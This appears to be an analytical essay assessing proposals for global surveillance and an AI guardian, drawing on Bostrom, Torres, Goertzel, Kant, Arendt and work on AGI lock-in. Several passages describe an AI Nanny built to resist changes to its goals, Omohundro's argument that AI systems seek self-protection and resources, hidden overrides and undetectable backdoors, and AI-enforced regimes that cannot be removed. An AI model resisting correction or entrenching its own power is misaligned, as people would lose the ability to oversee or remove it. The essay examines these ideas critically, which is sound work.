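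Surveillance can prevent an attack only if responders arrive in time to stop it. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, someone might assemble the bomb in minutes, so a police unit or drone would have to be within minutes of everyone on Earth, including people on remote farms.

Easy nukes also leave more room for policing to fail, because a bomb that police miss destroys a city and not a civilization. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, 80 cities would be destroyed if police stopped 99 per cent of them, and eight if police stopped 99.9 per cent. Either loss would be horrific but far below the roughly 1,200 cities needed to reach Bostrom's threshold by deaths alone. Near-perfect policing is essential mainly against weapons like his engineered pathogen, where one successful attack is enough.

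### How many innocent people it would flag

A system could catch every plotter by accusing everyone, so the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose, following Bostrom's guess of one in a million, that there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and that an AI flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter it found, because innocent people outnumber plotters by about a million to one.

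Bostrom predicts, without recommending it, that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of locking up anybody who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The system in the example meets neither standard, because it flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, which gives a flagged person only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being one. To reach a hundred innocent people per plotter, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one person in 10,000 without the AI missing more plotters. Even then, 800,000 innocent people would go to prison, compared with the more than 11 million people now in prison worldwide.

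Human officers would remove many false alarms, and most innocent people might face only a brief conversation with a voice from the tag. But officers make mistakes in both directions. If they cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people and wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the plotters, about 106 innocent people would remain for each plotter, close to Bostrom's figure. The police would then miss 476 plotters instead of 80, and the whole system would catch 94 per cent. That rate might be tolerable against small-scale terrorism, but it would be far too low against a pathogen that could kill billions.

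The example also assumes that the AI judges each person once, when it would actually be judging them all day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, or 8 million people, about three people in ten would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. The false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly, because a biologist growing viruses for a vaccine looks much more like a plotter than a bus driver does.

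Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen people and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. If the viewers judge independently and each wrongly suspects an innocent person 5 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of false alarms would reach the authorities. With an error rate of 10 per cent, more than half would. Few viewers would know how to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

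He also describes milder versions, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, or people under weak suspicion lose access to dangerous equipment. These would spare almost everyone, but someone would have to draw up the list using the same unreliable signs, and plotters not on it would go unwatched. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately AI can recognize preparations for mass destruction, and there have been very few real cases for it to learn from.

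### One state that refuses

Suppose every country except one runs a perfect Panopticon, and that country has 1 per cent of the world's people, about as many as Germany. If capable people are spread evenly, 10,000 of the million live there. The risk over a century is then 63 per cent, the same as if the whole world had 10,000 capable people and no policing. To keep it below 1 per cent, no more than about 800,000 people could live outside the system, and most UN member states have more people than that. Plotters could also move to the country that refused.

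This is why the policing Bostrom describes also requires a global authority that can compel states to cooperate. He calls a state that refuses to take part a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is otherwise admirably governed.

The argument is sound for a pathogen that crosses borders by itself. It is weaker for easy nukes, because a bomb built in the unpoliced country would still have to reach cities elsewhere, and other countries could search whatever crossed their borders.

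A state can also join the scheme but exempt some of its own people. A government that ran its own Panopticon would probably exclude its military laboratories, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned it. If one capable person in a thousand were exempt, the century's risk would be about 10 per cent. Outsiders would therefore have to monitor the people with the most dangerous skills, and governments would resist that more than any other part of the scheme.

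### Building it before anyone needs it

People could reasonably prefer to wait until a dangerous invention appears. Nielsen calls the Panopticon an extreme solution, best considered if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent.

Bostrom replies that the warning period could be far shorter than the years needed to build the system. A leading laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger looking for readers might explain how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Some dangers may never come with a clear warning, because people can deny them or because officials can't explain them without revealing how to cause the harm.

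The argument holds even with a longer warning. Suppose the blogger's post enabled a million people to act, each with a one in a million chance per year of causing devastation. The risk would be about 2 per cent in the first week, 8 per cent in the first month and more than 99 per cent over the five years that a crash programme might take. With only 10,000 capable people, the five-year risk would be about 5 per cent, and a government could sensibly start building after the discovery. Whether to build in advance therefore depends on how quickly a discovery would spread beyond specialists, which nobody can know beforehand.

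Bostrom's compromise is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. This would create the capacity for preventive policing that his argument requires while letting people keep most of their privacy. But a standby system would be hard to keep reliable, because engineers can't learn how often it flags innocent people without using it to monitor ordinary life. If they never did that, governments would switch on an untested system during a severe emergency.

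The other risk is that someone activates the surveillance system for a purpose it was not built for. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. The rules might work well for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government that panicked or turned malicious could use them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. A 1 per cent chance each year of someone doing so would mean a chance of about 63 per cent over a century.

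Bostrom gives two reasons why the risk might be worth taking. A careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a crisis, and so might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if it increased that risk, its protection against weapons of mass destruction might outweigh the increase. The first reason is plausible, because frightened governments build quickly and tend to leave out safeguards. But a government in a crisis could also take over the careful project's cameras and remove the safeguards, which would be faster than starting from nothing.

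### Structured transparency

Bostrom proposes a safeguard called "structured transparency", a system designed so that each official learns only what a particular decision requires and several independent bodies must agree before the system reveals any information. Cryptographers can already enforce the second condition by, for example, splitting a decryption key into five parts so that any three, but no fewer, will unlock a recording.

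If five keyholders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent, much lower than the 10 per cent risk of trusting one person. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing when an urgent alarm comes, there is the same 0.9 per cent chance that at least three are unavailable and the police can't see a real plot in time. This is nearly ninety times the 0.01 per cent failure rate of a system that stops 99.99 per cent of attempts. Both calculations assume that the keyholders are independent, which they wouldn't be if one government appointed all five.

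Engineers have built or designed such systems for narrow tasks. Computer scientists at Yale showed in 2014 how police could find the phone numbers present near several crime scenes without seeing any others. SecureDNA, a system that Esvelt helped develop, screens orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazards while keeping both the order and the list encrypted.

Apple came closest to doing this for a large population. In 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with known images of child sexual abuse. Apple could decrypt matching pictures only after an account had about thirty of them, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers made harmless pictures that the matching software confused with others. Critics also feared that governments would demand searches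 for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Apple could promise so few false alarms because its software looked for copies of known images. SecureDNA likewise searches for known hazards. But a global guardian is supposed to notice weapons that nobody has listed, so the AI would have to interpret unfamiliar behaviour, which makes false alarms more common. It would also have to do this for billions of people, and computing on encrypted data is still far slower than ordinary computing. Nobody appears to have built such a system for continuous video of a whole population.

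Nielsen cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge put users first. But Signal protects its users largely by collecting almost no data about them, and a Panopticon can't do that because it has to collect nearly everything.

Cryptography can stop one official from opening a recording, but it can't stop a ruler who commands the police from ordering everyone to wear a new tag with different software. Bostrom says in a note that people might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover its flaws only after a period of normal use. Even if the project worked as its designers intended, he adds, it might inspire other surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards.

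## Why the guardian would be an AI

Anyone who controlled a worldwide surveillance system could abuse it, and no human office seems safe enough to hold that much power. One proposed solution is Premise 5, the claim that only AI could police individuals and restrain states well enough. Its supporters add that a machine need not share the greed and fear that corrupt human rulers.

### Torres's supersingleton

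Torres, a philosopher who studies global catastrophes, argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and destructive uses, are giving terrorists and other non-state actors powers of attack that only governments used to have. Some scholars have therefore proposed that liberal states become slightly less liberal and put their citizens under mass surveillance. Torres thinks this is a poor remedy because the spread of destructive power also weakens the states that would carry out the surveillance. Torres sees only one plausible escape at present, a "supersingleton", which is a world order run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. Torres concludes that researchers should give priority to the control problem, meaning how to ensure that an AI more intelligent than people benefits them, but does not offer a plan for putting such an AI in power.

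In a Nautilus article, Torres explains why states would weaken. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state as a bargain in which people give up some freedom in exchange for safety. The state can't provide that safety if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else. Torres uses Deudney's word "omniviolence" for a world in which a few people can kill very many, and takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Three people send trucks carrying ten million tiny armed drones towards New York, and if one drone in ten finds a target, a million people die.

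That would be a terrible attack, but it would be harder to carry out than one with easy nukes. Somebody would have to make ten million drones and fit them with explosives, so governments could watch the factories. A million deaths would also be far below Bostrom's threshold.

Torres's other example is a man in California who tricked women and teenage girls into installing malware, then recorded and blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, but he might have escaped justice in a country that was unable or unwilling to prosecute. This shows that criminals can operate across borders more easily than police can. Better extradition agreements would help, so the example supports stronger global governance but gives no particular reason to put an AI in charge.

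Technology also strengthens states. The cameras and cheap storage that would make Bostrom's Panopticon possible came from the same progress that empowers terrorists, and China's government doesn't appear to be losing control of its citizens. Torres's argument depends on technology helping attackers more than it helps police, which may be true of engineered pathogens but isn't obviously true in general. If it were true, the attackers could also threaten whoever was building the superintelligence.

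In the podcast interview *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, Torres discusses why mass surveillance must be asymmetrical, so that the watchers see the public but the public can't see everything the watchers do. The conversation then moves from the danger of dystopian government to a benevolent superintelligence. In the Nautilus article, Torres says that if an algorithm governed like a "Philosopher King", people would not have to worry constantly about anyone misusing their data.

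Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" and asks whether anybody has a better idea. The strength of such an argument depends on how complete its list of alternatives is, and Torres admits that defensive technologies might stay ahead of offensive ones, or that somebody might think of something new.

Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has since become a prominent critic of the communities where such ideas spread. In a 2021 essay, Torres criticized Bostrom for suggesting that people should seriously consider worldwide surveillance. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they blame for the race to build superhuman AI. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label stereotypes a varied set of people. Torres's later views are hard to reconcile with hoping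 that the race will produce a benevolent ruler, but the 2019 argument still has to be judged on its own merits.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* This "mildly superhuman" system would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can foresee the result. He called it a nanny because nannies watch over children while they grow up and then leave.

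The Nanny would be "mildly" superhuman, about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

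Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that humans will become less able to monitor them. He adds that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably produce a good Singularity, and that limiting technology for a very long time is undesirable. He admits that he finds the idea of a Nanny odious, but he thinks the same of government.

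The Nanny would eventually hand power to a more intelligent AI, and the plan does not provide for returning it to people. This makes the planned end less reassuring than the name suggests, since children eventually run their own lives. Researchers would also have to develop the successor under the supervision of a Nanny charged with stopping technologies that threaten the Nanny.

A fixed term also poorly matches how long the danger might last. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes when people can afford adequate protection against it, and may never close if no protection is possible. The term could therefore end too early or long after anyone needed the Nanny. Goertzel calls the 200 years arbitrary. If the problems remained unsolved, he would consider launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, and if people solved them after 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180.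 *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which would conflict with Goertzel's view that permanent limits are undesirable.

The rule about majorities is weak protection too. If a strong majority means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 per cent of people, nearly five billion, opposed. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

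Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a more ambitious goal in 2004. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Relying on shared wishes would be better than counting votes. But as Goertzel points out, nobody knows how to build such a system. People also want to run their own affairs. If that wish survived more knowledge and reflection, an AI that followed it would refuse most of the power a guardian needs.

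### Three roles for AI

The word "AI" in premise 5 covers arrangements that differ greatly in who has the last word.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who has the final say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Carries out particular tasks for existing institutions | People | Software that screens DNA orders |
| AI monitoring | Watches everybody and raises alarms | People | Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon |
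| AI rule | Makes binding decisions and enforces them | The AI | Torres's supersingleton, Goertzel's Nanny |

The danger in premise 1 and the unreliable cooperation in premise 2 are good reasons to use AI tools, which could strengthen every part of the patchwork in premise 3. Premise 4 also supports AI monitoring, because people couldn't do the watching. If one guard could follow 100 people at once, watching eight billion people around the clock in three shifts would take 240 million guards.

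None of these premises supports AI rule. Premise 4 says that someone must hold the powers of policing and global governance, but a human body with AI assistants could hold them. To justify AI rule and not just AI monitoring, an advocate has to show that people are incapable of making the final decisions or too corrupt to make them.

Human officers could probably handle the number of decisions. In the earlier example, an AI wrongly flagged 8 million people a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, far fewer than the number of police officers in the United States alone.

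Accuracy is a better argument for an AI guardian. If human officers wrongly cleared 5 per cent of plotters, the system could not stop the required 99.99 per cent of attempts. A government could send each alarm to four independent officers and let any one of them order an arrest, which would reduce the misses to about one plotter in 160,000. But if each officer wrongly suspected 10 per cent of innocent people, about a third of the innocent people flagged would face arrest, or 2.8 million a day. Without the officers, the AI would act against all 8 million people flagged each day. AI rule would do better only if the AI judged far more accurately, and officials could then get most of the benefit by following its advice.

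Officials can also be too slow, since some attacks might take only minutes. A law could let the AI lock a laboratory or detain a suspect immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a day, so that people kept the final say. But a judge who finds the AI almost always right may stop checking its orders, and AI monitoring could turn into AI rule without anyone having chosen it.

The argument from corruption is stronger. Goertzel argues that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. He's probably right that a machine need not want wealth or flattery, but it could abuse power for other reasons. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Goertzel answers that this applies mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none.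 That seems doubtful, because a system without equals can still achieve more with more resources, and it still fails at its task if somebody switches it off.

Human government also has a safeguard that a single AI would lack, because its staff are many different people and some of them may refuse an order. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If copies of one AI ran the police, they would probably all share the same flaws.

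### Who would build it

Goertzel sees two ways to install a Nanny. Either someone asserts power without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments cooperate more closely than they do today. He thinks leaders will find cooperation easier once the risks are obvious.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who also accepts premise 2. Governments that could agree to submit to an AI guardian could presumably agree to inspect one another's laboratories, which is a much smaller concession. If they can't agree even to inspections, one country or company has to create the guardian alone.

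The newsletter essay *Lev-AI-athan* describes a version in which the first group to build human-level AI uses its lead to stop everyone else from using the technology dangerously. It compares this to Bertrand Russell's hope for an American nuclear monopoly. Rivals would probably resort to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Bostrom counts a race to build such an AI as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, so trying to build the guardian might itself be a black ball.

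In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the danger increased with the number of teams and with how much the teams knew about one another's capabilities, which suggests that openness could make a race more dangerous.

*Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess 2020) argues that humankind should not build such machines until somebody can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. But Bess, a historian, thinks the historical record gives little reason to expect that much restraint. The failures of cooperation that are supposed to show why people need a guardian are also a reason to expect that they would build it carelessly. In the earlier invented example, a guardian removed three percentage points more risk than the patchwork did. If building the guardian carried more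 than a three-point risk of catastrophe, the project would do more harm than good, even if the guardian then worked as planned.

Goertzel concedes that the builders might also keep control for themselves by hiding an override that made the Nanny obey only them. He thinks they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password, and he would prefer an open, international and democratic project. Inspecting the finished system might not be enough to find an override, so outsiders would have to watch the training itself. Cryptographers showed in 2022 that the people who train an AI model can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that nobody else could feasibly detect.

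Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* suggests that talk of a coming superintelligence makes the companies building it look like indispensable go-betweens who need enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. The fact that these companies benefit from the claim doesn't show that it is false, but it is a good reason not to let them decide whether the world needs a guardian.

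### The circularity objection

The case for AI rule assumes an AI that is safe to trust, and whether anyone can build one is one of the main open questions. Tabarrok, who wrote *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, made this point in a reply to a commenter. He wrote that if "properly aligned" means that a superintelligence does what is good for people, it's nearly a tautology that things would go well under one. He added that this doesn't help answer Bostrom's question, which is what would happen if states had somewhat more AI surveillance than they have now.

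LessWrong's reference entry *Nanny AI* reports a similar objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny is supposed to buy time to solve those problems, so on their view it would come too late to do that.

Goertzel finds this implausible. A friendly superintelligence would have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, whereas the Nanny would stay much as its makers built it. He has a point about that problem. But in both cases, someone has to state goals that give good results in unforeseen situations, get the AI to adopt them, and check that it has. Goertzel expected to do this with a system whose goals engineers had written out explicitly. He accepted that it might be a more serious problem with an AI that its designers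 understood poorly, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading models also fit that description, since they learn from enormous amounts of data and their makers understand only part of what goes on inside them.

The argument is only partly circular. If researchers did learn to build a trustworthy superintelligence, engineered pathogens would still be dangerous, and the AI might be the best defence against them. The objection mainly limits what a guardian can protect against, because it can't protect people from the first untrustworthy superintelligence or from anything else that arrives before the guardian does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress in AI will bring, but that others will come first.

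The same work may contain the best argument for human incapacity. It predicts that AI will speed up change so much that institutions will have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If that's right, treaties negotiated at Cold War pace will come too late. This weakens the case for relying on today's institutions, but it doesn't show that an AI should rule, because faster advice and inspection might be enough.

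### AI as an aid to treaties

AI tools might also weaken premise 2 by making agreements easier to reach and to check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would reveal no secrets. This could avoid the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, under which inspections would have shown the Americans where to bomb.

Inspection can deter a government even when it is far from perfect. Suppose cheating on a treaty would gain a state $10 billion if undetected and cost it $40 billion in sanctions if detected. The state would expect to lose money by cheating once the chance of detection passed 20 per cent, so raising that chance from 10 to 30 per cent would deter it.

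There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In an experiment Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024, small groups of British people discussed divisive political questions. Participants preferred a group statement drafted by an AI to one drafted by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. The advantage was modest, and the participants were volunteers who lost nothing by compromising, whereas diplomats negotiating over weapons have much more at stake.

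Both sides would also have to trust the inspecting AI. A Russian government would be unlikely to accept one trained in the United States, because it could contain a well-hidden backdoor, so the two countries might have to train it together. Forethought warns that AI could distort a society's shared understanding as easily as improve it, and forged evidence of cheating could destroy a working treaty.

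Sanctions, like other forms of deterrence, would not stop the apocalyptic residual. They might also fail to stop a race to superintelligence, because a government that expected to dominate the world by winning could decide that no sanction was large enough to matter.

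## Kant's soulless despotism and a ruler no one can leave

An AI steward could work exactly as its builders intended and still become a ruler that people wanted to remove. Premise 6 depends partly on whether they could remove it. More than two centuries ago, the philosopher Immanuel Kant concluded that one ruler over the whole world would be worse than many rival states, although he regarded their rivalry as a state of war. He was thinking of human governments, but some of his objections would still apply to an AI steward, though not all.

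### What Kant wrote

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant set out terms on which states could end war for good. In the essay's *First Supplement*, he explained why he expected human nature to push states towards peace even against their will, and he warned against a world state. "Laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", he wrote. A universal monarchy, in which one state had absorbed all the others, would therefore become a "soulless despotism" that would stifle the "seeds of the good" and then collapse into anarchy.

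Kant's warning combines claims about distance, human development and how such a state would end. He doesn't explain the "seeds of the good" here, but he probably meant people's reason and moral capacities. In a 1784 essay he argued that people develop these partly through rivalry with one another. A despot can keep the peace by making everyone weak, and Kant called such a peace the "burial ground of freedom". He preferred a peace among strong states that kept one another in balance.

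Kant expressed the same worry in two related works. In "Theory and Practice" (1793), he expected constant war to drive states towards a common constitution. But he noted that states that grew too large had more than once ended in the most fearful despotism, and suggested a federation under agreed laws instead. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a union of all states would be too large to govern or to protect each member, while several such unions would go to war with one another. He concluded that states could never fully achieve perpetual peace but had a duty to keep moving closer to it.

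### Did he reject every world state?

Another passage of *Perpetual Peace*, the Second Definitive Article, seems to contradict the warning. There Kant argues that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states do not want this, he settles for a "negative surrogate", a voluntary league that tries to prevent war and could break down at any time. Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations*, blames the many contradictory readings on the vagueness of Kant's three texts.

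Most scholars have taken Kant to reject world government altogether. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant rejected only a merger under one dominant state, and that his ideal remained a world federation with the power to enforce its laws. On her reading, the league of states he proposed was meant to prepare the way for that federation.

On this reading, the problem is how the federation comes about. Kant thought that people without any government could rightly force one another to form a state, because even bad laws were better than none. States already have laws, and a powerful coalition that forced them into a union could destroy rights their citizens already had. Kleingeld thinks Kant's objection would hold even if the coalition meant well. A tyrant's subjects may want to get rid of him without wanting to join that particular union, and forcing them to join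 takes the decision away from them.

Other scholars disagree about how much force Kant allowed. Mikalsen (2010) describes a rival interpretation by Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka that lets states compel one another to join. In *Kant's 'Bund'*, Katz (2018) disputes Kleingeld's claim that the federation in Kant's 1784 essay was coercive and argues that it was voluntary.

The dispute matters because the American philosopher John Rawls relied on Kant when he rejected world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls says a world government would be either "a global despotism" or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions fought for their freedom. Kleingeld replies that Kant gave these reasons for opposing a dominant state, so Rawls still needs an argument against a voluntary federation.

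Rawls's prediction could be right even if he misread Kant. But his empire is fragile because its regions can rebel, and a steward that watched everybody could stop them from organizing. An AI steward might avoid civil strife only by becoming the despotism Rawls warned about.

Kant's definition of despotism also fits an AI steward closely. He calls a government despotic when it carries out laws it made itself, so that the ruler treats the public will as his own. An AI that wrote the safety rules, watched for violations and punished them would be a despot in this sense, however kindly it behaved. Goertzel's Nanny and Torres's supersingleton both seem to qualify. A human federation that used AI tools would not be despotic in this sense if different bodies made and enforced its laws.

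Greater intelligence wouldn't change this. In a note, Kant imagines "the great Aeon", the most sublime mind short of God, and finds no reason why he should have only the duty to obey and the Aeon only the right to command. In another note, he argues that having good rulers proves nothing about a form of government. Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but Rome had no constitution that could keep out his bad successor, Commodus. A machine would need no heir, as an advocate of AI rule could point out, and that would remove one source of bad rulers. But people would be just as helpless if the machine itself ruled badly.

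### Distance, development and collapse

The claim about distance was more plausible in 1795, when a letter from London could take five months or more to reach Calcutta and officials abroad often had to decide for themselves. Governments now send orders around the world in a fraction of a second, and India's government rules more people than the whole world had in Kant's lifetime. An AI steward could go further by using copies of itself everywhere in place of ambitious governors who might pursue their own interests.

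Laws can also lose force because people far away do not regard them as their own. Bostrom accepts that people might see a world authority as less legitimate than their national governments, and that its remoteness might cause it to drift from the public interest. An AI could enforce unpopular laws without anyone's loyalty, but that would be the kind of despotism Kant feared.

The claim about human development holds up better. Bostrom thinks people might become bland and conventional if they believed everything they said was on the record. He also lists the loss of useful competition between states as a drawback of global governance. He calls a world under one government a "single point of failure", because a bad regime could forbid the experiments that might reveal a better way to live.

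Suppose each of 200 independent governments has a 1 per cent chance per decade of discovering a valuable reform. The chance that at least one of them finds it in a given decade is about 87 per cent, and the others can then copy it. A single government with the same ability has a 1 per cent chance. In 1978 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore, whose prosperity made China's poverty hard to excuse, and China began its market reforms soon afterwards. If China had governed the whole world, Deng would have had no richer countries to visit.

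A world government could let its provinces experiment, as China did with its special economic zones from 1980. But the zones existed because the central government allowed them, and a government is least likely to allow experiments that threaten its own power.

Competition between states has also done great harm. Kant condemned the European trading powers for treating America and much of Africa as lands without owners, and for spreading war and famine in India. He also expected commerce gradually to replace war, so he did not think progress would always require fighting. A steward that stopped only weapons of mass destruction could leave nations free to compete in trade, science and government. Its damage to the "seeds of the good" would depend mainly on how narrow its powers remained.

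Some ways of life might not survive even a narrow steward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political philosopher Michael Walzer doubts that a global state could accommodate cultures and orthodox religions that need a degree of separation. Under Bostrom's Panopticon, for example, the Amish, who avoid much modern technology, would have to wear cameras around their necks.

Kant's claim about collapse was the hopeful part of his warning, because it meant that the despotism would end. He also thought despots could undermine themselves without a general collapse. Kleingeld explains that Kant believed the costs of war had brought down the old French monarchy and opened the way to reform. A world steward would have no foreign wars to bankrupt it.

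If AI removed the remaining causes of collapse, Kant's objection would become stronger. A despotism with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 100 years on average, but one with a 0.001 per cent chance lasts 100,000 years.

The steward's collapse would be dangerous if people could by then make a devastating weapon, because anarchy would leave nobody to stop them. Anyone who expects such weapons to remain a permanent danger must therefore want a permanent steward. But the features that would make a steward a reliable protector would also make a bad one impossible to remove.

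### A ruler no one can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things from within, which he called voice. The option to leave often strengthens voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a customer who can go elsewhere. But exit can weaken voice if the people most likely to fight for reform leave first.

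Hirschman later wrote about East Germany, which showed both effects. More than two and a half million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it later got rid of some troublesome critics by sending them to the West. But when Hungary opened its border in 1989, the flight of tens of thousands of East Germans encouraged many others to protest at home, and the Wall was open by the end of the year.

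If no one could leave, reformers would at least stay, but their ruler could always reach them. Edward Gibbon made this point about Rome in *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). A European tyrant of Gibbon's day had to worry about his neighbours, and his victims could find safety abroad. But the Roman empire filled the known world, and once one man ruled it, it became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A fugitive who reached the frontier would find deserts, hostile tribes or dependent kings who would gladly hand him back.

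Gibbon exaggerated a little, since some Romans did escape to Parthia, the rival empire in the east. An AI steward could make his description literally true. To protect against an engineered pathogen, Bostrom's scheme would have to cover every country, and a system that denied plotters a refuge would deny dissidents one too. Better administration could not solve this, because in such cases the plan requires that no refuge exist.

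Kant argued that a country may turn a stranger away only if this would not cause his destruction. The rule resembles modern asylum law, but it is useless when there is no other country to flee to.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt objected to world sovereignty on similar grounds. She had fled Nazi Germany and spent eighteen years without citizenship. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she called the idea of one sovereign power holding all the means of violence a "forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She thought politics depends on many peoples limiting one another, and that a world state would end it. She hoped instead for a worldwide federation.

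Arendt also knew how badly a world of separate states treats people whom no state will accept. But in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she warned that even a world citizenship nobody could lose would guarantee nothing. A united humanity might one day decide by democratic vote that it would be better off without some of its members, and no one outside could protect them.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

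Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once established, cannot be changed from inside or outside. No human regime has achieved it, because every regime depends on people who die, disagree or refuse to cooperate. An AI steward might depend on people much less.

| What has weakened or ended regimes | Example | How an AI steward might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain moved to democracy after Franco died in 1975 | Software does not age, and copies can replace damaged machines |
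| Enforcers hold back | East German forces did not fire on the crowds in Leipzig in October 1989 | Machines do the enforcing |
| The money runs out | Near-bankruptcy led the French king to summon a national assembly in 1789 | Robots produce what the regime needs |
| A foreign army invades | Tanzanian troops overthrew Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979 | No foreign armies remain |
| Successors change its aims | Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet Union in 1985 | Copies check their goals against a stored original |

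In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, has been built. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursued those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would need overwhelming power at the start, which it could have if, for example, the world's main economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

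They rely partly on error correction, the technique that computers use to keep data intact. Suppose a steward stores five copies of its goals, each with a one in a thousand chance of corruption in any year, and once a year it replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority. Corruption could take over only if at least three copies failed in the same year, which has about a one in 100 million chance of happening. Extra copies would reduce that chance much further. People can't protect their values this way, since each generation has to teach them to the next.

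Goals also need interpreting when circumstances change, and a steward could keep the exact wording of its goals while gradually changing how it interprets them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store its original AI systems and restart them to ask how they would apply the goals to a new case. That seems workable if the originals could understand a world very different from the one they were built in.

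The argument shows at most that such an institution is technically possible. Nobody has run a complex AI system unattended for even a few decades, and errors that affected every copy at once would invalidate the calculation. But a bad regime that lasted a few centuries, rather than millions of years, would already harm many billions of people, which is enough to cast doubt on premise 6.

Bostrom raises a more disturbing possibility in a note. Rulers today usually avoid killing a large share of their own people because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force and robot workers could remove both deterrents. Bostrom thinks these technologies would probably weaken the motive too, since a ruler who was already safe and rich would gain little from the killing. This argument is much less reassuring about rulers driven by ideology than about those driven by greed.

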